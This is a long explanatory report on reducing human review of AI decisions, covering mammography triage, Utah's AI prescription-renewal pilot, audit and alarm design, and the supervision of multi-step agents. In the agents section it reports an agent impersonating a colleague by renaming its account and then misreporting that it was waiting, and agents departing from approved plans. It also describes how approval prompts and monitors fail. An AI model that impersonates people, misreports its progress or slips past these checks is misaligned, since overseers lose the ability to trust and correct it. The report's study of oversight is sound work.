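The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. But it also recalled 14.8% more women, and it failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls, which set the largest acceptable relative increase in advance at 5%. It recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, roughly the same yield as for ordinary recalls. It found 10% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and don't always become dangerous.

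To judge whether clearing scans automatically is safe, we have to look at the 19,917 scans that the AI strategy left unread. The extra cancers are not evidence of safety, because they and the extra recalls all came from scans that radiologists had read with the AI's help. Usual double reading found 11 cancers among the cleared scans, which is about one in 1,800 of them but 5.6% of all the cancers that usual reading found. Clearing these scans saved the radiologists 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of those 11 cancers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what they would do with the time. If they used it on the scans where the AI helped them find more cancers, women as a group would probably gain.

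Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography) scans, which made up fewer than half of all scans. For those scans, the AI strategy saved work but left the number of cancers found about the same. Eleven cases are too few to be conclusive, but they are a good reason to test a separate threshold for each type of scan.

A stricter threshold would miss fewer cancers but save less work. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, an earlier study with an unusually high share of cancers, clearing exams that scored 5 or below saved 47% of the reading but missed 7% of the cancers. Clearing only exams that scored 1 or 2 saved 17% of the reading and missed 1% of the cancers.

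The recall rate may partly reflect local practice. In the Córdoba programme, one reader can recall a woman without anyone else agreeing, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the programme. A programme that settles disagreements by discussion might recall fewer women.

### A reader for every scan in Sweden

In MASAI, the Swedish trial that found more cancers with 44% less reading, a radiologist still read every scan. The AI's score determined how many radiologists read it. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scoring 10 went to two.

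MASAI, unlike the Córdoba trial, could also compare interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. In Córdoba, radiologists reading in the usual way could still recall a woman whose scan the AI had cleared, so nobody knows how many interval cancers there would have been without their readings. In MASAI, each woman's scan went through only one of the two methods. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% reduction is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI method was no worse.

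If one radiologist had read each cleared scan, as in Sweden, we estimate that the Córdoba trial would have needed 42,685 readings, a reduction of 31.8%, which is half of what it achieved with no radiologist reading those scans. A hospital deciding whether to let the AI clear scans alone would also have to settle who is responsible for a cancer in a scan that no radiologist read. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, say that the hospital would first need automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI.

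### Google's threshold in the NHS

A threshold can go wrong even when the AI still ranks cases well. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated a Google system meant to replace the second of the two human readers of each mammogram in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On scans from 115,973 women, taken mostly around 2016, the system found 54% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and raised slightly more false alarms than that reader.

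The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 London screening sites in late 2023 and early 2024, with thresholds based on the older scans. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team's target was a recall rate within two percentage points of the human readers' rate. After they raised the thresholds, the system's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, but was still 10% at the second, more than five points above the human readers' rate there.

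The system's AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases, stayed at 0.98 throughout. Its scores had shifted upwards as a group, so a threshold that suited the old scans flagged too many of the new ones. Newer scanners were one likely cause. Among the old scans, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those imaged on the older model. The human readers had also become more reluctant to recall women, which widened the gap.

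Kelly and colleagues noticed the problem quickly because recalls are easy to count. They couldn't have relied on missed cancers, since there were only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women and many missed ones would take years to appear. The scores had also shifted upward, which is easier to notice. In a system that clears low-scoring scans, a downward shift would send home more women with cancer and shorten the radiologists' queue, which might look like an improvement. The refunds office should therefore track the share of requests that the AI decides alone. If it jumps from 60% to 75% in a week, the manager should find out why before treating the reduced workload as a saving.

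### Confident errors

No threshold can catch an error to which the AI gives a high confidence score. The 11 cancers in Córdoba were errors of this kind, and most were subtle. Raising the threshold helps only if the AI is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that when the scores rank cases badly, the error rate their method can guarantee may be far from the one the user asked for.

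Fraud is a particular problem because fraudsters aim for high scores. A forged receipt with every detail in the expected place may score 99, while an honest customer's crumpled photograph scores 60. Under selective prediction, the office would pay the forger at once and investigate the honest customer. The office therefore still needs a person to review every large claim, whatever its score, and clerks to audit a random sample of the AI's decisions. A sample of 200 would contain about one error at the usual rate of 0.5%, and about ten if a new type of forgery raised the rate to 5%.

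### A queue made up only of hard cases

Selective prediction also changes the reviewer's job. At a threshold of 95, the reviewer sees 4,000 requests instead of 10,000, but they are the ones the AI was least sure of, and people may find many of them difficult too.

Deferred cases take longer to review. The $5 a case is an average, and if the deferred requests cost $10 each and the others $1.67, deferring saves the office $10,000 a month in reviewers' time instead of $30,000. Kelly and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated Google's system as the second reader. The number of ordinary human readings fell by 46%, but the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two people had, so the readings needed to settle disagreements rose by 60%. The simulation counted each of those as five ordinary readings, so total reading time fell by only 32%. Córdoba's 63.6% also measures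 readings rather than time, so the saving in time there was probably smaller.

The reviewer's catch rate may also change. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that selecting cases makes them unlike the calibration cases, and the cases deferred to a reviewer differ from them too. A catch rate of 60% on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of the rate on deferred ones. If the reviewer caught only 40% of the errors in deferred requests, the monthly cost at a threshold of 95 would rise from $121,300 to about $158,900. The catch rate could also be above 60%, since people tend to look harder when errors are common. The office can measure the rate by planting its known errors among the deferred requests.

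Tiredness matters more when every case is hard. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a system that counts the cases a person has already handled and sets upper and lower limits on that person's share. The lower limit keeps the reviewer in practice, although it reduces the work saved.

As a simpler precaution, the office could add 500 of the AI's high-scoring decisions to the review queue each month, in the same format as the deferred ones, at a cost of $2,500. Reviewers would then keep seeing ordinary valid claims. They would normally change six or seven of the 500 decisions, so 20 changes would suggest that the AI was making more errors in cases it scored highly.

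## Removing human review in stages

A deployer can also remove human review gradually. A person approves every decision at first, later checks decisions after they take effect, and finally checks only a sample. Each step relies on evidence from the one before, much as a driverless-car company can use a small fleet's record to justify running a larger fleet. Utah has been trying this gradual approach since January 2026 with an AI system that renews prescriptions.

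### How the Utah pilot works

Normally, only licensed professionals can prescribe drugs in Utah, but a state office can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 it did so for Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. Doctronic's AI looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't change a dose or start a new drug, and the roughly 190 drugs it can renew don't include controlled substances.

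The three phases come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed this agreement, although its title includes the word "Draft".

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
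| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts of the phases differ. Fortune (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and then a random 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now has to reach 250 by itself, and the office must approve the move. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase 2 as a 10% sample, which would skip the full review of the next 1,000 patients. But the Utah Department of Commerce confirmed in April, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a clinician must review phase 2 prescriptions soon after the AI issues them.

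In phase 1, a doctor reviews each case before the patient can collect the drug. From phase 2, the AI acts alone, because a patient may collect the drug before a doctor has looked at the case. Reviewing every case afterwards still protects patients if it happens quickly, since a doctor who spots a mistake on the second day of a 90-day supply can phone the patient. In phase 3, at least nine patients in ten don't get this later review.

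### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor didn't agree, a second one looked at the case. At least one doctor judged the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720. The first doctor questioned about 65 of these, and the second sided with the AI on about 43, leaving 22 that neither doctor had accepted. The AI passed the other 280 requests to a doctor. Doctors judged 69% of these referrals correct and 31% overly cautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's office welcomed this caution in a new system and wasn't in a hurry to reduce it.

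Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 100 renewals, the true rate of agreement could be from 84% to 96%. If it came from 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

Before the pilot, Doctronic said that its AI matched doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure was for treatment plans in a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, where the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases. The study didn't test renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions, which is a different task, so the lower figure from the pilot doesn't mean that the AI got worse.

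The signed agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a rate that Doctronic has to reach. In a similar Utah pilot, where the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, the AI needs more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's AI would miss the first threshold whether the state counted its agreement rate as 91% or 97%.

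### What 250 clean reviews could prove

Suppose doctors had found no errors in 250 renewals during phase 1. By the 3/*n* rule, the AI's error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Finding no errors would be reassuring about common errors but not about rare, dangerous ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that 250 reviews contained none of these mistakes, and a 29% chance that even the full 1,250 reviews of phases 1 and 2 contained none.

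The original rule was even weaker, because 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. Requiring 250 prescriptions in each medication group is an improvement, but how much it helps depends on how the drugs are grouped. The agreement's list of drugs puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two anticoagulants that can cause serious bleeding. If the pilot groups drugs this way, 200 uneventful aspirin renewals could count toward the 250 needed to move apixaban to phase 2.

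Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. A patient who forgets to mention a kidney problem will probably forget each time, so three renewals for that patient provide less information than one renewal each for three patients.

### Whether agreement measures error

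The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance. They also review the AI's recommendation rather than decide from scratch, and earlier experiments found that people who see an AI's suggestion tend to adopt it. Neither fact shows that these doctors were lenient, and they did question 9% of the renewals. But an independent doctor who decided without seeing the AI's answer would provide better evidence.

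A less obvious problem is that the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the same information as the AI, namely the patient's answers and a record of dispensed drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what this leaves out, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings and notes from a hospital stay. If a patient's kidneys are failing and the information doesn't show it, both the AI and the doctor may approve a drug that has become dangerous, and the results would count their shared error as agreement.

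Some disagreements, however, aren't errors. In the 9% of cases that the first doctor questioned, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, which might have confirmed that the renewal was fine. Doctors also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

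The 97% figure is higher than a more balanced count would give, because a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. Suppose the second doctor had read every recommended renewal and also questioned 9%, with 3% questioned by both. Then at least one doctor would have questioned 15%, and both would have accepted only 85%. The same AI could therefore score 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on the counting rule. A deployer should choose that rule before seeing the cases.

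A better test for Utah would be to take 250 renewals at random, obtain each patient's full health record, have outside doctors decide on each renewal without seeing the AI's answer, and phone the patients three months later to ask what had happened to them. This would cost more per case than the current review, but it would measure errors that the current review can't detect.

Doctronic graded the cases of disagreement from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to an update about three months after launch on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. This is encouraging, but a doctor had approved every one of those renewals, so the results reflect the AI and the doctors together and don't show what would happen in phase 2 without the doctors.

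### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that each refill calls for a fresh clinical decision about dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the pilot only after it went live.

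The state refused the next day. Officials said the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They also said that practising medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks. This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the board's main worry about renewing drugs without a doctor, because the state's argument stops applying when phase 2 begins.

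The office made a stronger case in its May memorandum, arguing that ordinary renewals often fall well short of what the board described. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and patients who run out of a drug may stop taking it. A fair evaluation would compare the AI with those alternatives, not with a careful doctor who has the full record. But the office also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

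The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video appointment. It instead recommended that the company encourage patients to accept one of these and that it record why any patient declines. It also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. For example, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding before renewing apixaban, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The office has since removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

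Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, worried that patients could miss check-ups if AI renewed their prescriptions. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, according to the summary of her commentary in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). An AI could make every renewal correctly and still leave more high blood pressure or cancer undetected, and measuring its agreement with doctors would not reveal the problem.

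The pilot also divides responsibility awkwardly. A licensed doctor's name will appear on every renewal, including those no doctor has seen beforehand. The state has agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, but injured patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for malpractice, and the office asked the company to delete that clause.

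### The pilot at the end of 2026

In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026). About a month later, the pilot was still in phase 1. Its initial 12-month term ended in October. An extension isn't automatic, and it is unclear whether the state has granted one.

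In March, Mello criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started such an evaluation, but it doesn't seem to have produced any public results. The office also has no robust evidence yet that the pilot helps patients, because it planned to measure most benefits in later phases. Meanwhile, the wider programme has grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October it included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

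So far, the pilot has tested the AI only under full review, so it hasn't shown how well the AI does alone. The state deserves credit for the slow pace, since it could have treated the schedule as binding and moved to the next stage after the first 250 patients.

Changes to the system could undermine the evidence collected so far. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its escalations too cautious. The 91% applies to the cautious version. A tuned version would also approve some requests that the cautious version escalates as doubtful, and those approvals are likely to contain more errors than the rest. Doctors should review that group separately before the AI approves any of it alone.

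### A procedure for handing over

Utah's experience suggests a procedure that other deployers could adapt.

1. **Fix the entry criteria before the first case.** The criteria should cover the number of cases, who judges them, what counts as an error and how many errors the AI may make. For the refunds office, the least-regret rule allowed 8 errors in 250. Utah's pilots for acne and physiotherapy require at least 95% agreement and no case in which the AI missed a condition that should have made it stop. Adding a condition of this second kind is sensible, because a good average can hide one very dangerous mistake. Percentages can also sound stricter than they are. An AI with 4 disagreements in 250 would pass Legion's 98% test, although its true rate of disagreement could be 3.6%.

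2. **Hand over one class of case at a time.** The office might begin with returns of less than $100 within the refund window, which are common and cheap to get wrong. Foreign orders would wait for their own test. Cases belong in the same class if the AI is likely to get them wrong for the same reasons, which is why aspirin and apixaban make a poor pair.

3. **Check everything afterwards, then a random sample.** A period of full review after the decision shows how the AI performs when customers receive its answers directly. The office can then reduce the checks to a random sample.

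4. **Set the alarm in advance.** The office should write down how many errors in a week will trigger action, and who has to act. A manager who decides afterwards whether 11 errors is a lot will find reasons to wait.

5. **Keep a way back.** The office needs to be able to restore full review within a day, for one class or for all of them.

### How quickly a 10% audit reveals a rise in errors

Suppose the refunds AI acts alone on all 10,000 requests a month and is wrong 2% of the time. Experienced clerks investigate a random 10%, or about 250 requests a week, and normally find about 5 errors. Then the supplier changes something and the error rate rises to 5%, which is above the break-even rate of 3.7%. The clerks should now find 12 or 13 errors a week on average, but the weekly count varies by chance at either error rate. The alarm therefore has to be set at a count that is rarely reached when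 the error rate is 2% but usually reached when it is 5%.

| Errors in a week that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms at 2% | Chance of an alarm in the first week at 5% | Chance within two weeks | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 weeks | 81% | 96% | 1.2 weeks |
| 11 | 78 weeks | 71% | 92% | 1.4 weeks |
| 12 | 201 weeks | 60% | 84% | 1.7 weeks |

With the alarm at 11 errors, the office would usually notice the rise within two weeks. By then the AI would have made, on average, about 105 more wrong decisions than usual, costing $42,000. The clerks would also need time to investigate, and the delay would be a few days longer if the rise began in the middle of a week.

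At $40 a case, this audit of 1,000 requests costs $40,000 a month, nearly all of the $41,200 the office saves by letting the AI act alone. An ordinary reviewer would do it for $5,000, but reviewers miss 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. They would change about 5 of the 250 decisions in a normal week and 10 in a bad one, so the two would be much harder to tell apart. An alarm set at 12 changes a week would go off falsely about every two years and take three and a half weeks on average to detect the rise in errors.

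The cheaper audit is still the better choice. Waiting two more weeks to detect a jump in errors costs the office about $63,000 each time, even if it could fix the fault as soon as it noticed. The careful audit costs an extra $35,000 a month, so it would save money only if errors jumped about every other month. Spending the same $5,000 on 125 careful investigations a month would be worse, because a sample that small would take about seven weeks to reveal the rise at the same false alarm rate. The clerks should spend their time rechecking the few decisions that reviewers change.

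The number of audited cases matters more than the percentage. If the AI handles only one class of 3,000 requests a month, a careful 10% audit covers 75 a week. An alarm set at 5 errors would then take about three weeks on average to go off, with about one false alarm a year. Small classes therefore need a larger percentage of their cases audited, at least in their first months.

A simple weekly limit also counts only one week's errors at a time. Three weeks with 10 errors each are strong evidence of a problem, but they would never set off an alarm set at 11. Factories have long solved this with a running total, known as a CUSUM. Each week the office adds that week's errors to the total and subtracts 8, setting the total to zero if it would be negative. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 5. With careful investigations, this takes about 1.7 weeks to detect the rise to 5%, the same as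 a weekly limit of 12, but it gives a false alarm only about once every seven years instead of once every four.

Checking the audit results each day reveals a much larger failure sooner. Careful clerks who audit 50 cases a day would find 6 or more errors on an ordinary day only about once in eight years. If an update made the system get every request wrong, they would find that many within the first hour or so of auditing, though the office would still need its limit on payments to contain the damage.

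Random audits are much worse at finding rare, dangerous errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous and Utah's pilot handled 1,000 renewals a month, a 10% sample would include a dangerous one about every ten months. Phase 3 therefore also has to rely on other warnings, such as patients' complaints and pharmacists' questions about renewals. Pharmacists can question the AI's renewals because the agreement requires Doctronic to label them.

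### When to restore full review

Full review of the affected cases should resume when the alarm goes off, when a change to the AI, its instructions or its data makes the original test out of date (even if the audit still looks normal), or when a single error is too serious to wait for a second. In Utah's acne and physiotherapy pilots, for example, companies must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and every case then goes back to a doctor.

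The refunds office can afford to act on a false alarm. A week of unnecessary full review costs about $10,300 more than letting the AI keep acting alone, and with the alarm set at 11 errors, this would happen roughly every 18 months. During that week, the clerks can investigate a few hundred extra cases to find out whether the error rate has risen. If it has, the AI should have to pass the original entry test again, with new cases and the same pass mark, before it acts alone.

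The office also needs enough reviewers to restore full review if the alarm goes off. At ten minutes a case, checking 10,000 requests a month takes about ten full-time reviewers, while a 10% audit keeps only one of them busy. If the other nine have left, the office can only stop the AI and let the queue grow. It could instead move the nine to other work nearby and bring each back to audit for a few days a month, which would also keep them in practice. A deployer that can't afford this should estimate the harm a backlog would do before it removes the reviewers.

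## Supervising software agents that take many steps

An audit of the refunds AI checks a sample of separate decisions, each of which is right or wrong. Auditing is harder when the office deploys a software agent, an AI system with tools that let it run code, edit records or send messages. To settle a disputed claim, an agent might read the customer's emails, find the order, ask the courier about the parcel, work out the amount, pay it and correct the stock list. This could take 20 steps, and a person could check all of them, a few or only the outcome.

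### Why an agent's error rate is harder to state

An agent can take a wrong step and still complete its task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A test of whether the agent fetched the code would record one failure but not the renamed account. If somebody had answered, it might have recorded a success. The paper therefore distinguishes completing a task from completing it within the rules, and treats a safe stop as a third outcome. An agent's error rate can differ depending on which of these is measured.

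Agents' tasks also vary more than refund requests do. A lost receipt might take an agent one minute, while a dispute over a bulk order might take several hours. An average over both does not describe either one accurately, and it changes with the mix of tasks.

Errors can also stay hidden for most of a run. Wang and colleagues traced each of 95 failed runs to its original fault. The median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median delay before a fault became visible was 67% of the run. Reviewers who check only finished work would learn of most such faults long after they could have been easy to fix.

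Average success rates can hide rare but serious misconduct. An agent that settles 999 claims correctly and deletes the customer database while handling the thousandth has a 99.9% success rate.

### What happens to 95% over 20 steps

If an agent's steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is *p*ⁿ. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the usual example of an agent that gets 95% of steps right and so completes 20 in a row only about 36% of the time. To complete 95% of 20-step tasks, the agent would have to get about 99.7% of steps right.

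Real agents do better on long tasks than multiplying their success rates on single subtasks would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) tested 19 models on simulated business software, using single subtasks and chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20. Its actual rate was 72.7%. Across all the models, the predicted rate was 41% and the actual rate was 74%. These overall figures exclude two sets of tasks whose longest chains no model finished.

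Lenient grading explains part of the gap, because agents didn't need 20 separate successes to pass a 20-subtask chain. The grade depended only on the last subtask and the earlier ones that subtask relied on, and successful runs typically made only 14 calls to the software.

Errors also cluster within tasks. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 20 steps each and gets 95% of the 2,000 steps right, making 100 errors. About 36 tasks will be free of errors if the errors are independent, compared with 75 if they come four to a task. Alenezi calls *p*ⁿ, the estimate that assumes independence, an upper bound because one error can lead to others, but for a given average accuracy, this kind of clustering leaves more tasks free of errors. It also makes the failed tasks worse, which matters if the agent is sending payments.

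Self-correction can help, though less than one might hope. An agent that repaired half its errors before moving on would raise its step accuracy from 95% to 97.5%, and its success over 20 steps from 36% to 60%. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, reports that models correcting themselves without outside feedback don't reliably improve and sometimes get worse. In one comparison it cites, the strongest model repaired 16.7% of its own errors. At that rate, success over 20 steps would rise from 36% to 43%, and the gain would disappear if the agent also spoiled 1% of its correct steps. A failed software test or a courier's record gives the agent better evidence of an error than its own judgment does.

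Agents can fail even when they have good evidence of an error, because they don't act on it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs that an agent rescued, since it contains only failures. An AI model annotated the runs, although the fault locations it identified were broadly compatible with earlier human labels.

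Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that the risk is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person five hours would then complete 80% of tasks about a third as long, and 99% of tasks about four minutes long. Zhao writes in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that Ord has since withdrawn the idea and concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

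Zhao argues that a curve of success against task length can't show this either. Suppose an agent is given equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and gets 99% of steps right in the easy ones and 90% in the hard ones. It fails in 37% of tasks over the first ten steps, but in only 25% of the remaining tasks over the next ten. The failure rate falls even though no task has become safer, because most of the hard tasks have already failed and those that remain are mostly easy.

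In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, largely because it came with a longer list to search. The task was artificial, but the result is a good reason not to measure *p* on short tasks and extrapolate to longer ones.

The refunds office should instead test the agent on complete claims of the length it will handle. If 80 unrelated claims all go well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is again just below 3.7%, whatever happened at each step. The office should also run some claims several times, because a customer gets only one attempt and an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. In Wan and colleagues' tests, models passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but between 42% and 86%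 all five times, depending on the model.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on what users do come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked by default for permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

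Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. The users had all joined within about five months, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged around five a day and may already have differed from lighter users when they joined. They may also have set harder tasks. Experienced users still left 91% of turns alone, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they don't intervene much more often than less experienced users.

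An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. We can't calculate the share of errors that users catch without a count of the errors that nobody interrupted.

The same study found some human involvement in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones, which are the hardest to supervise. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the actions and often couldn't see what happened after an action left its systems.

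Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. A controlled test provides better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

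An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects with their own files at risk. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent stops less often. Even so, the gap between the testers and the check is so large that clicking "approve" doesn't look like a strong safeguard. In August 2026 the company began replacing approval requests with the automatic check as the default on several plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

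### Four ways to supervise an agent

The refunds office could divide the same reviewer's time in several ways.

| Method | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A dangerous action, before it happens | Harm from a series of actions that each look safe | A pause at every step |
| Approve the plan | A misunderstood task or a bad approach | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and departures from it | One careful reading at the start |
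| Watch and interrupt | An agent that drifts, loops or gets stuck | Fast actions, and errors that look normal on screen | Attention throughout the run |
| Check only the result | A wrong or incomplete answer | Side effects, and harm already done | One check, plus the work of redoing failures |

**Approving each action.** The office's $5 pays for about ten minutes of review, or 30 seconds for each of 20 steps. The reviewer's own mistakes also compound. Suppose the agent gets 99% of steps right and so completes 82% of claims. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would raise that to 92%. But if the reviewer also wrongly changes 1% of correct steps, and each such change spoils the claim, the success rate falls to 76%. That is a worst case, because an agent can often find another route after a needless refusal. Still, the risk of reviewer mistakes is a reason to ask for approval only at the few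 steps where a wrong action would do serious harm and be hard to undo.

**Approving the plan.** Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that they read the plans, but it isn't an error rate, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Early review also makes sense because 37 of the 95 faults in Wang and colleagues' sample arose while agents were setting up the task or deciding what to do. But an agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed it would. Software can compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent when they differ.

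A person who watches the agent and can interrupt it is on the loop, and faces the problems of attention that Bainbridge described. This works better when the agent also asks for help when it needs it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions may still come at the wrong moments. A simple alarm can replace some of the watching, and one that went off after ten turns without progress would have ended the wait for Alex Turner much sooner.

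In Wan and colleagues' 20-subtask chains, again excluding the two sets that no model finished, 77% of the failed runs left the simulated software in the correct state but ended with a wrong or incomplete answer. Checking only the final answer would catch these failures but could easily miss the opposite case, such as an agent that sends the customer a correct reply after changing the wrong account. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, a content filter stopped the agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

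The value of a final check depends on what does the checking. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks checks from most to least rigorous: tests with a definite answer, fixed rules, later results in the real world, another model's opinion, and a person's approval. Of 50 public recipes for letting programming agents run by themselves, 35 relied mainly on definite tests or fixed rules, 11 on another model, and one on a person. Programming suits definite tests and fixed rules because software can test software. The refunds office could automatically confirm that a payment doesn't exceed the price of the order, but it couldn't use such a test to determine whether a customer's account of a missing parcel is true.

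For most claims, the office would do best to combine methods. It could approve one plan for each common type of claim, let software enforce the limits, hold large payments for a person to review, and investigate a random sample of finished cases. The investigation should include the agent's log for each case, since the result alone wouldn't show that an account had been renamed.

### When to take back control and when to return it

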